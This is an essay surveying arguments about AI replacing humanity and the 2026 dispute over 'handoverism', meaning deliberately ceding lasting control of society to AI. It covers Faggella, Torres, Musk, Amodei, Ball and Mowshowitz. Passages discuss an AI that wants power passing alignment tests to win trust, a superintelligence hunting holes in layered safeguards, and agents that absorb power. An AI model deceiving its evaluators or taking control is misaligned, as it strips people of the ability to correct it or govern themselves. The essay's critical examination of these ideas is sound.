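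Accelerationism differed from Extropianism mainly in its politics. It gave people in the industry a slogan against regulation just as governments began to consider regulating, and it attracted rich allies. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Wright reports listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

But Andreessen expected people to master the cosmos and didn't call for their replacement. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* describes him as predicting a golden age of abundance, with overregulation as the main danger. A subheading in Wright's article says tech executives believe *Homo sapiens* "must step out of the way", yet the article quotes no statement to that effect from the three men it discusses most. Peter Thiel said, after a well-known hesitation, that the human race should survive, and Elon Musk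 wanted to protect it with colonies on other planets. All three may be reckless about human extinction, but these statements don't show that they want it.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has done more than anyone to organise supporters of succession. He wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

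Faggella's two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and that it must keep producing new abilities and new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis. He borrowed the word "potentia" from Spinoza for the whole range of powers that help living things survive, and he wants this range to keep growing long after humans have stopped contributing to it. The writer David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, could explain potentia only as "the spark of life", and understood Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

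| Imagined successor | Conscious? | Keeps producing something new? | Worthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules (2004) | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's mind without boredom (2009) | Yes | No | No |
| A calculator the size of the solar system | Probably not | No | No |
| A conscious conqueror that exterminates its rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he adds a third criterion |

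As the first three rows show, Faggella's criteria rule out the empty futures that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about. They don't rule out the conqueror in the fourth row, because a cruel successor can also have the power to survive. The phrase "morally valuable" would have to exclude it on its own. There is also no reliable test for consciousness in machines, so a society that followed Faggella's advice would have to step aside without knowing whether its successor was conscious.

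Of the ideas on the lists, Goertzel's growth in the complexity of patterns is the closest to Faggella's view, and de Garis's Cosmists shared his sense of cosmic mission. Unlike the Cosmists, Faggella thinks most of the AIs people might build would be unworthy to succeed humanity. He regards a race between companies as a bad way to choose a successor and has called for international coordination. In practice, this puts him closer to some AI safety advocates than to the accelerationists, at least until someone builds an AI he considers worthy.

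### The symposia of 2025

Faggella gathered his supporters at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco in June 2025. Wired sent a reporter, and Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* summarises the report. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". He told Wired that people at the big laboratories knew AGI was likely to end humanity but had incentives not to talk about it.

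Reporters established that the event took place, as well as its location and subject. The description of the guests comes from the host, who had reason to make them sound important. His claim about the laboratories is even harder to check because, by his own account, the people involved keep quiet.

A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel (2026) describes it in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

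The host was joking. He may have been right about the room, but nobody counted, and Carson, for one, attended without agreeing. The joke also suggests that this was a minority view in 2025, since its chief organiser expected to be outnumbered everywhere else.

### How many people agree

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI researchers who would accept humanity's replacement. Guesses of 5 to 10% circulate online, but they are based on personal impressions, and people tend to remember the researchers who shocked them. A proper survey would also have to specify when humanity would be replaced and by what, since a researcher might accept extinction in a thousand years but not in ten, or accept uploads but not designed machines.

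Headlines have made the problem worse. Landymore's report on Price's essay is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but in the text these figures are only "pretty okay" with the prospect. Sutton wasn't keeping his views secret either, since he shared them with a newspaper. Opponents can be just as careless. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) writes that roughly 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want digital beings to take over. Torres is surely right that most people don't, but cites no survey to support the figure.

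Even a small minority could matter. If 5% of researchers held the view and a company hired at random, a team of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of 50 would have a 92% chance. Companies don't hire at random, so some teams may have none and others several. The writer Jasmine Sun made a similar point in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, saying that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape what happens to everyone else. It troubled Sun that prominent people in the field could not even agree that humans should stay in control, and Sun had noticed that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. If cautious people keep quiet to avoid that label, successionists will seem more numerous than they are.

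### Why the idea spreads, and what critics offer instead

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, tried to explain why AI succession appeals to people, setting aside whether it is a true idea. He started from the discomfort of people who build AI, who want to think of themselves as good but keep hearing that their work may kill everyone. He argued that a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that discomfort, so it will attract believers whatever its merits. Kulveit expected people to keep assembling new versions from ideas already in circulation, such as AIs as children, a widening circle of moral concern, and a low opinion of humanity.

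The debates on the lists are a partial test of Kulveit's explanation. Moravec had published his case by 1988, and subscribers debated it for years when computers could barely recognise a picture of a cat. Few subscribers built AI for a living, so most had no guilt about that work to ease. The explanation therefore works better for the idea's growth in the 2020s than for its origin. Moravec might be an exception, since he built robots and thought nobody could stop what was coming. Similar reasoning applies to those who warn of the danger, because people who enjoy feeling that they are saving the world have a motive to believe in it.

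Samuel traced the appeal of successionism to religion. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel and the host, Sean Illing, discussed how it borrows from old ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. Religious origins don't make an idea false, and many campaigners against slavery drew on religion too. The comparison is more useful as a warning about trust, because successionists ask people to give way to a being that is supposed to be better than they are when nobody can check whether it is.

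Samuel's answer is a new humanism that puts human beings back at the centre. Carson's remark in New York shows the appeal of this view and a problem it would face. Humans can stay at the centre if AI is only ever a tool. But if some AIs turn out to be conscious, calling them tools revives the question the Extropians were debating in July 1993, whether people could keep intelligent robots as slaves. A humanist can say that people should avoid building such minds, much as Yudkowsky did in 2008 when he imagined an AI that was deliberately not a person.

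Other critics included the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who wrote a Substack essay about people who welcome the end of humanity, and Shapiro, who used to hold the view. Shapiro thought people should listen to its supporters rather than diagnose them. He credits Max Tegmark with the clearest version of the argument, in *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's model, evolution fixes the bodies and behaviour of simple organisms, humans can change their behaviour by learning, and machines could redesign themselves entirely. Shapiro calls the model "entirely unassailable", since nothing in physics or engineering requires people to stay ahead of machines. He may be right, but the model only ranks forms of life by how much they can change. Tegmark, who founded an organisation to reduce the dangers of AI, never concluded that the most changeable form should take over.

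The writer Jack Despain Zhou objected to AI succession on behalf of his daughter. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, explains that he stayed out of arguments about AI until she was about to be born. He thinks that parents are right to put their children first and that humans are right to put people first, and he wanted it on record that "I do not consent". Moravec had dismissed this preference as chauvinism, but Zhou defends it openly. He denies that anyone can speak for humanity from a neutral standpoint. He also rejects the premise of Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme, because he sees every person and group as a coalition of competing wills, with no single volition that a machine could carry out.

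Zhou's position has the advantage of not depending on machines being bad. Even a worthy successor would have no right to his daughter's future without her agreement. But this loyalty gives an outsider no reason to take his side, and a conscious AI could claim the same loyalty to its own kind. His case is strongest as a claim that a few researchers who consider machines more valuable than people are not entitled to act on that judgement for everyone.

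### Torres on the word itself

Torres had attacked successionism for years, but in October 2026 they complained that journalists who wrote only about it were missing most of the problem. Torres (2026) writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* that they belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, and that a 2023 survey ranked them as the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk.

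Torres objects that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over, but insist on becoming those posthumans themselves. The following table illustrates the disagreement with examples from the whole history of the argument.

| | Biological humans die out | Biological humans live on |
|---|---|---|
| Machines built from scratch take over | Shiller recommends this; Sutton would accept it | Handover |
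| Humans turn themselves into machines | Paul and Cox | More |

"Successionism" normally refers to the outcome in the top left of the table. Torres also draws attention to the one in the bottom left, and calls both "pro-extinctionism". Torres describes a two-step programme in which people first create or become posthumans, who then replace humanity. The "coexistence view" is Torres's term for accepting the first step but rejecting the second.

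Torres names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of people who belong to the same movement as the successionists but are not successionists themselves. Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Amodei has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Both men have shown an interest in becoming posthuman, but the forecast that this would lead to human extinction is Torres's own.

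Torres calls coexistence "totally implausible", arguing that ordinary people would be useless to posthumans while using up resources, and so would be unlikely to last long. That is too strong, because people today protect many things that earn nothing, including wilderness and old churches. Whether posthumans would do the same depends on what they value and how hard they have to compete. Torres's argument is still a fair criticism of anyone who promises coexistence without explaining what would enforce it.

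Torres makes the most serious charge against Yudkowsky, quoting him as wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. They also say he would prefer a future of digital beings in vast simulations. Yudkowsky answered this kind of charge in an interview, saying he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed their lives. He added that this trade was not on offer, because nobody knew how to build such beings and the machines people were building would destroy everything of value.

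The answer concedes part of Torres's case. Yudkowsky does not treat the survival of the biological species as absolutely required, as his 2009 essay on the fragility of value had already implied. But he has spent two decades arguing against building the machines, and by 2026 he was calling for a treaty to prevent them. A term that groups him with Sutton describes their philosophies better than it describes what either wants people to do now.

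### Musk's bootloader

According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), Musk tweeted on 3 August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly likely they were. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.

Musk returned to the subject on 5 October 2026, replying to another user who had recalled that he was already writing "SI" for superintelligence in 2014. Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post had more than five million views by the time Torres copied it.

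| Reader | Reading |
|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry | The world's richest man is ready to replace humans with machines |
| Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist | Musk has torn off his mask and thinks humanity is nothing more than a bootloader |
| Dean Ball, of OpenAI | Musk says people are building a successor species |
| IBTimes UK | Musk has recast his old warning as a possible success, while keeping his worries about safety |
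| Zhou | Musk thinks this would be a good fate for humanity |

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) stays closest to what Musk wrote. He had changed his tone, now describing as a success what he had once hoped to avoid. But he didn't say that humans would or should die out. In 2014 he had hoped that people were not *just* a bootloader, and his new post is compatible with humans being a bootloader and still surviving. The post is also a one-line reply playing on his own old tweet, so it is weak evidence for what Miller called an "endgame".

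His other statements that year were mixed. In April he told a court about his quarrel with Larry Page, in which he had taken humanity's side. In September, according to Wright, he quickly endorsed Amodei's call for the leading laboratories to slow down. Then, in the week of the bootloader post, Anthropic banned users from repeatedly being cruel to its models, and Musk joined the argument that followed. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, quotes him as writing that cruelty to something that "believes it is experiencing pain" is not acceptable.

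Ball put the two posts together on 10 October and asked other users whether Musk was right. The two posts contain separate claims. Someone can oppose cruelty to pigs without wanting pigs to replace humanity, and someone who thinks machines feel nothing might still want them to carry on human science. It is unclear from what Musk wrote that week whether he meant that people's purpose is to launch machines and then disappear. If he did, he had adopted the position he attributed to Page.

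### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list met online to debate the future of AI: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and long-time leader of the movement. Kurzweil contributed a recorded interview. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists. It often credits arguments to unnamed "other participants", so the positions of the two camps are clearer than those of individuals.

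By 2026, Max More was warning about the danger of *not* building advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI might help to prevent it. Yudkowsky had used the same argument for haste in 2000, but by then he wanted AI development to stop.

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that nobody understands the inner workings of today's systems, and that a superintelligence built with such methods would kill everyone, without malice, because it had other uses for their atoms. Although he had marked regulation with a minus sign in 2001, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would consider humanity's survival a success even if it meant a conventional war.

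The others preferred what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, which stacks several imperfect safeguards so that the holes in one layer don't line up with those in the next. If three layers each miss one disaster in ten, independently of each other, only one in a thousand gets through all three. A superintelligence is harder to guard against this way because it could look for the holes, and a method that defeats one layer may well defeat the rest. The chance of a disaster getting through could then be much nearer to one in ten. Some participants hoped instead that today's language models would help to build a more transparent kind of AI that reasons like a scientist.

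They also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", an old joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the threshold had been 160 in 1999, it would have fallen to 142 by 2026, and on the usual scale the share of people above it would have risen about eighty-fold, from one in 32,000 to one in 390. This was another form of the fear Joy had expressed in 2000. The reply, close to the one Moravec had given him at Stanford, was to build a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences instead of trying to control everybody.

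Somebody suggested that if nobody can align a powerful AI, people should enhance their brains or merge with the machines. Vinge had recommended this in 1993, and den Otter had wanted to do it before anyone else. Yudkowsky, who had called it too slow in 1998, was still sceptical. He and Sandberg also discussed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Each thought he might have invented it before Bostrom made it famous.

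In Mindplex's account, none of the four argued that humanity should die out. Max More wanted the people now alive to keep living, much as he had in 1995. Mindplex's writer went further than any of the four. He called AIs "our mind children" and urged readers to make peace with a future that belongs to them. He wanted this peace to be based on trade and concessions from both sides, and thought people should treat AIs as part of humanity.

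Vita-More told the other three that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but added, "We're not aligned." The writer took this as a sign that humans and machines could live with their differences too. But Yudkowsky's argument was about a mind that could overpower everyone, and none of the four could have overpowered the others.

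## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

Sutton and Faggella were willing to let machines outlive humanity. In the autumn of 2026, people at AI companies began arguing in public about a milder proposal, in which humans survive but deliberately give AI lasting control over society. This transfer of control is a *handover*, and the view that it would be a good outcome is "handoverism". Moravec's pensioners on a protected Earth would have lived under a similar arrangement, although he expected other machines to eventually take the planet from them.

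Opponents of handing control to AI can't rely on the argument against extinction, because a handover that goes as planned would kill nobody. Some say people should decide their own future even if an AI would decide better. Others doubt that anyone could know in advance that the AI would keep treating people well.

### From a Harvard lecture to a denial

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, lectured at Harvard on 22 October. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will become better than people at running companies and governments, and will gradually take charge of both. Ball despised this consensus, but according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people shared it because they thought the outcome inevitable, whether or not they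 thought it good.

On 11 November, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reported a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. He expected a superintelligent AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred something else, but he thought it was too late to stop superintelligence, and he feared everyone dying more than he feared AI rule. Teslo, a scientist and writer, couldn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live in one.

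The word "handoverism" spread quickly. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) credits the investor Bill Gurley with bringing it to many more people on 16 November. Two days later, Ball published his lecture on OpenAI's website as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). On 19 November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) accused effective altruists of being too open to handing the future to AI.

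The argument turned to Anthropic on 25 November, when the Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at the company thought humans should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. That afternoon, Mills (2026) reported the denial in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* without correcting or withdrawing the first story.

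Two replies disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. On 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial was consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public. The next day, Williams (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from "much more explicit" statements by other leaders of the company.

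The companies also had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and on the day of the quarrel its share price fell below its level on the day of the offering. Mowshowitz suspected that Axios's term for the critics, "top AI executives", was largely code for a line that often came from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

### What Axios reported

Mills relied on unnamed people "familiar with internal discussions" for the views of Anthropic's staff. They described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Readers can't tell whether these sources worked at Anthropic or how they knew what its employees thought. Their account may well be accurate, and it resembles what Teslo heard, but it doesn't show how common the view is, since "some" could mean ten people or several hundred.

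The report also cited a slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, apparently discussing the same slide, traced it to a 2023 presentation of the company's safety policy. He doubted that it had received full corporate approval and pointed out that the words weren't Amodei's. Someone at Anthropic presumably wrote them, perhaps as a joke, but one old slide is weak evidence of the company's plans.

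"Free will" was a poor phrase for the subject, because someone who lives under a dictator still has free will but has no say in how the country is run. Axios attributed to Anthropic's staff a view about giving up some decisions, which critics thought might lead to the loss of free will. Amodei could therefore deny the accusation about free will without addressing the narrower claim, but he went further and also rejected government by AI.

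### How many people want a handover

Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies, but names no survey behind the figure. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, and the essay draws on conversations and overheard remarks there, so the number is best read as one writer's impression of a particular social circle.

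Even a careful count of that kind would be imprecise. If Teslo had picked 20 people at random and 7 (35%) had supported handover, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. The people a newcomer happens to meet are also not a random sample, and those with startling opinions are easier to remember.

Measured support also depends on how a survey words its question. The laboratory worker expected a handover and preferred it to extinction, but would have liked something else, so a survey could record him as a supporter or an opponent. Teslo is more confident about which view has more support, writing that most people in these circles want humanity to survive and that successionism doesn't seem common.

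### Whether it is inevitable

People who think a handover is inevitable usually cite competition. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than betting on intelligent machines. Whatever organisations set out to do, he wrote, they end up hastening the arrival of those machines and "giving more of oneself" to them. Bostrom had described a similar process in 2004, in which uploaded minds that insisted on making their own decisions would lose business to those that rented a module to decide for them.

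Ball answered in his lecture that believers in the silent consensus had expected AI to displace people much faster than it has. If somebody had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment. This is a fair point about speed, but weak evidence about where the process ends. An AI could take over the decisions of a few thousand executives and officials while most people kept their jobs. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and said that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human-run ones.

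Before he joined OpenAI, Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people arguably lost control of technology 50,000 years ago. If that is right, human control has always meant something more specific than steering technology as a whole, such as the power to remove a bad government, and a handover would take that away. People can use that power without being cleverer than the officials who work for them.

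The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI is not inevitable, and he proposes ways to prevent it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but he is describing people receiving almost unimaginable power. Someone can consistently think that powerful AI is inevitable and that people need not let it rule them.

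### Whether it is the best outcome on offer

The essayist Scott Alexander has defended handover more openly than anyone at the companies. Parekh lists five versions of the idea, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud, so a Night Watchman AI would presumably leave most decisions to people. Goertzel had considered a similar idea in 2004, an AI "Big Brother" that would prevent dangerous research.

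Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the last version. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Such an AI would know more than any government and, by assumption, want what is good for people, so human instructions could only make things worse. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI wants what is good for people. A mistake would be permanent, and an AI that wanted power would have every reason to pass alignment tests.

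Supporters also have to choose what kind of AI should take over. An essay published by the research group Forethought argues that any handoff should be to AIs that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when that means departing from current practice. The writer fears that AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today. The essay treats whether to hand over control as a separate question, so an opponent of handover could accept its advice in case one happens anyway.

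Yudkowsky had a similar worry about his contemporaries' mistakes when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, but his AI would have worked from what people would want after reflection. An AI that follows its own moral reasoning is closer to the one he trusted in 1998. If it reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, people would have to decide whether it had discovered something true or gone wrong, and after a handover their decision would make no difference.

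The laboratory worker's reasoning also resembles what Yudkowsky told den Otter in March 1999, when he argued that the chance of a kind Power was worth taking because the likely alternative was death. Den Otter refused to live at any Power's mercy. A little arithmetic shows how far apart such people can be while agreeing on every probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a handover has a 60% chance of producing a kind ruler, that an attempt to keep control of superintelligence has a 30% chance of success, and that failure means extinction in both cases. Score self-government as 1, extinction as 0 and life under a kind AI as *h*:

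value of a handover = 0.6 × *h*

value of trying to keep control = 0.3 × 1

A handover is better whenever *h* is above one half, so someone who thinks life under a kind AI would be nearly as good as self-government should choose the handover. Den Otter would have put *h* at zero. Mills reports Elon Musk's prediction that after superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors", and readers' estimates of *h* will depend partly on how they feel about living as well-kept pets.

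Amodei's objection doesn't fit this calculation, because he says people should *never* trade self-determination for security. Taken literally, that would rule out a handover even if it were the safest course, and would put him closer to den Otter than to Yudkowsky. He may have meant security only in the ordinary political sense, as when a government asks for emergency powers.

Unlike today's critics, den Otter wanted to become a Power himself. Ball wants people to use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". Musk is closer to den Otter, because he has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that humans keep an advantage.

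The two views are similar, but nothing shows that the unnamed laboratory worker had heard of den Otter. Their views may be linked indirectly through effective altruism, which took some of its main arguments from Bostrom and where Williams says handoverism is mainstream. But Bostrom's calculations about the distant future don't cover who should govern it.

### Amodei's line between tasks and government

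Amodei thinks his critics confuse giving AI the power to govern people, which he opposes, with letting it do particular tasks with less and less human help, about which he has mixed views. He said that more independence for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases", such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, Amodei also wrote in his post that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to rule by AI. Even if a wise dictator ran the trains and hospitals better than an elected government, people would still have good reason to refuse him, because nobody authorised him and nobody could remove him.

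The line is clear for the cases Amodei chose but harder to find in some of his earlier remarks, which Mills collected. The table compares both with what people could still refuse or undo.

| Activity | What Amodei has said | What people would still control |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Clearly desirable in many cases (November 2026) | The destination, and which cars the law allows |
| Designing a cancer drug | Clearly desirable in many cases (November 2026) | Whether to approve the drug and whether to take it |
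| Leading a research group | AIs will be in charge and "ordering humans" around (November 2024) | Which groups to fund and whether to join one |
| Fighting with fully autonomous weapons | May eventually be needed to defend democracy (February 2026) | Whether to deploy them, but not each decision to kill |
| Distributing income by what AIs think worth rewarding | One possible future economy (2024) | Everything or nothing, depending on whether a vote could change the rules |

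The first three rows are tasks, but the last two involve force and the division of wealth, which are among the main things governments do. An AI that distributed everyone's income would be governing them, even if its designers called the job something else. Amodei offered that economy only as a possibility, and suggested that the AIs' judgements might derive from human values. He also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where they make worse decisions than an AI would, which supports his denial.

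Gradual change can also erode the distinction. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims a day, and ten officials check its decisions. If each check takes ten minutes, the officials can together check 480 claims in an eight-hour day, or 4.8% of the total. If the workload grows tenfold and the staff does not, they check less than 0.5%. The officials then have little idea of what the agency does, even though nobody has voted to let a machine govern. The passage by Kaczynski that alarmed Bill Joy warned of the same kind of drift. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the two questions are becoming harder to separate.

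So the distinction works as a rule about who has final authority, but a list of tasks can't show who has it. People keep that authority only if they can still understand what the AI is doing and have a practical way to stop it. Amodei seems to accept this for *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI builds a better successor. He wrote that it may be necessary to limit this process, and repeated Anthropic's position that it would be unsafe for its model Claude to build the next frontier model without real human oversight and understanding.

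A vote wouldn't completely settle the matter either. Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and a majority might one day use such a process to hand control to AI. If later voters couldn't reverse that decision, they would be like people whose grandparents had elected a dictator for life.

### What the companies say and do

When Axios asked about the company's views, a spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic also says that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that present models may hold mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

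That reason is narrower than Amodei's. It would no longer apply once people had good grounds to trust a model, whereas his argument from legitimacy applies even to a perfect AI. The constitution therefore fits either a plan to keep people in charge for good or a plan to keep them in charge only until the machines are ready. This ambiguity gives Williams some reason for suspicion, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic has chosen the second plan. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz.

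Amodei insisted that nobody who had read him carefully could reasonably conclude that he wanted AI to govern (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that he didn't explain his earlier remarks. It also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, compared with the figure of over 80% that the company gave in June, so the share left to people roughly halved in a few months. People may still choose what to build and review the results, but the more code Claude writes, the harder it becomes to meet Amodei's own condition that people understand it.

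Anthropic has also accepted losses to keep people in control. In February 2026 it refused to let the American government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, and the government then barred it from federal contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, says that OpenAI was among the companies that quickly stepped in. Amodei said that same month that democracies might eventually need such weapons, which suggests that he may have been refusing them only for the time being.

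OpenAI's public language is firmer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". But he seems to use "agency" in more than one sense. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an earlier interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. He was explaining why OpenAI's safety guardrails are looser than Anthropic's, so "agency" there meant customers' freedom to use a powerful tool. Customers could have plenty of that freedom in a society that AI governs, as shoppers do under some dictatorships.

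Ball says at the top of his essay that the views are his own, so it isn't OpenAI policy. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) had already said in August that the blog would generally carry its authors' opinions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and found it hard to imagine humans controlling unrestrained self-improvement. Both men were saying what they want, and neither statement commits a company to stop at a particular point.

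Amodei made the same complaint about his rivals, saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, agreed with him. The complaint is largely fair, and it applies to Anthropic as well, since every leading company sells models that do more and more without help.

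The executives' appeals to democracy also go further than anything they have signed. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Governments can't enforce the commitment, so it can hardly ensure that people keep final authority over AI.

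### Not building superintelligence

Mowshowitz thinks this argument leaves out the only tolerable alternative to a handover, which is not building superintelligence. He thinks every other alternative he knows of would either lead to something worse or soon fail, so anyone who rejects a handover should oppose building superintelligence. In the invented example above, he would lower the 30% chance of keeping control to almost zero. At 3%, a handover would be better for anyone who puts *h* above a twentieth, unless there were a third option.

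Mowshowitz's best example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants humans to stay in charge. Barak would use AI to monitor other AIs, and would keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead of badly behaved ones that the badly behaved ones could never endanger the world. Barak says this will fail on the current path because progress is too fast. It would need a speed limit, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thought Barak's post was excellent of its kind, but took it as further evidence that the companies have no plan.

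This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of alternatives, and he invited people to suggest a better one. A limit strict enough to make Barak's proposal work might also mean not building superintelligence for a long time. Aguirre goes further in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, arguing in the subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, companies racing to build such agents won't be able to control them as they hope, and the people who lose control won't get the deliberate, negotiated handover that its supporters imagine.

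Anyone who refuses to build such machines still faces the question Vinge asked in 1993 of how to stop others from building them. Yudkowsky's answer was a treaty backed by the threat of air strikes. A milder measure has public support. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, though this is a smaller request than a permanent ban.

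Some people who would accept a handover also want a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, and objects mainly to those who would rather have individual companies stop on their own. Someone can consistently want a pause and think a handover is the best choice if the pause never comes. Teslo told the New York Times that some of the people building AI in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop by themselves.
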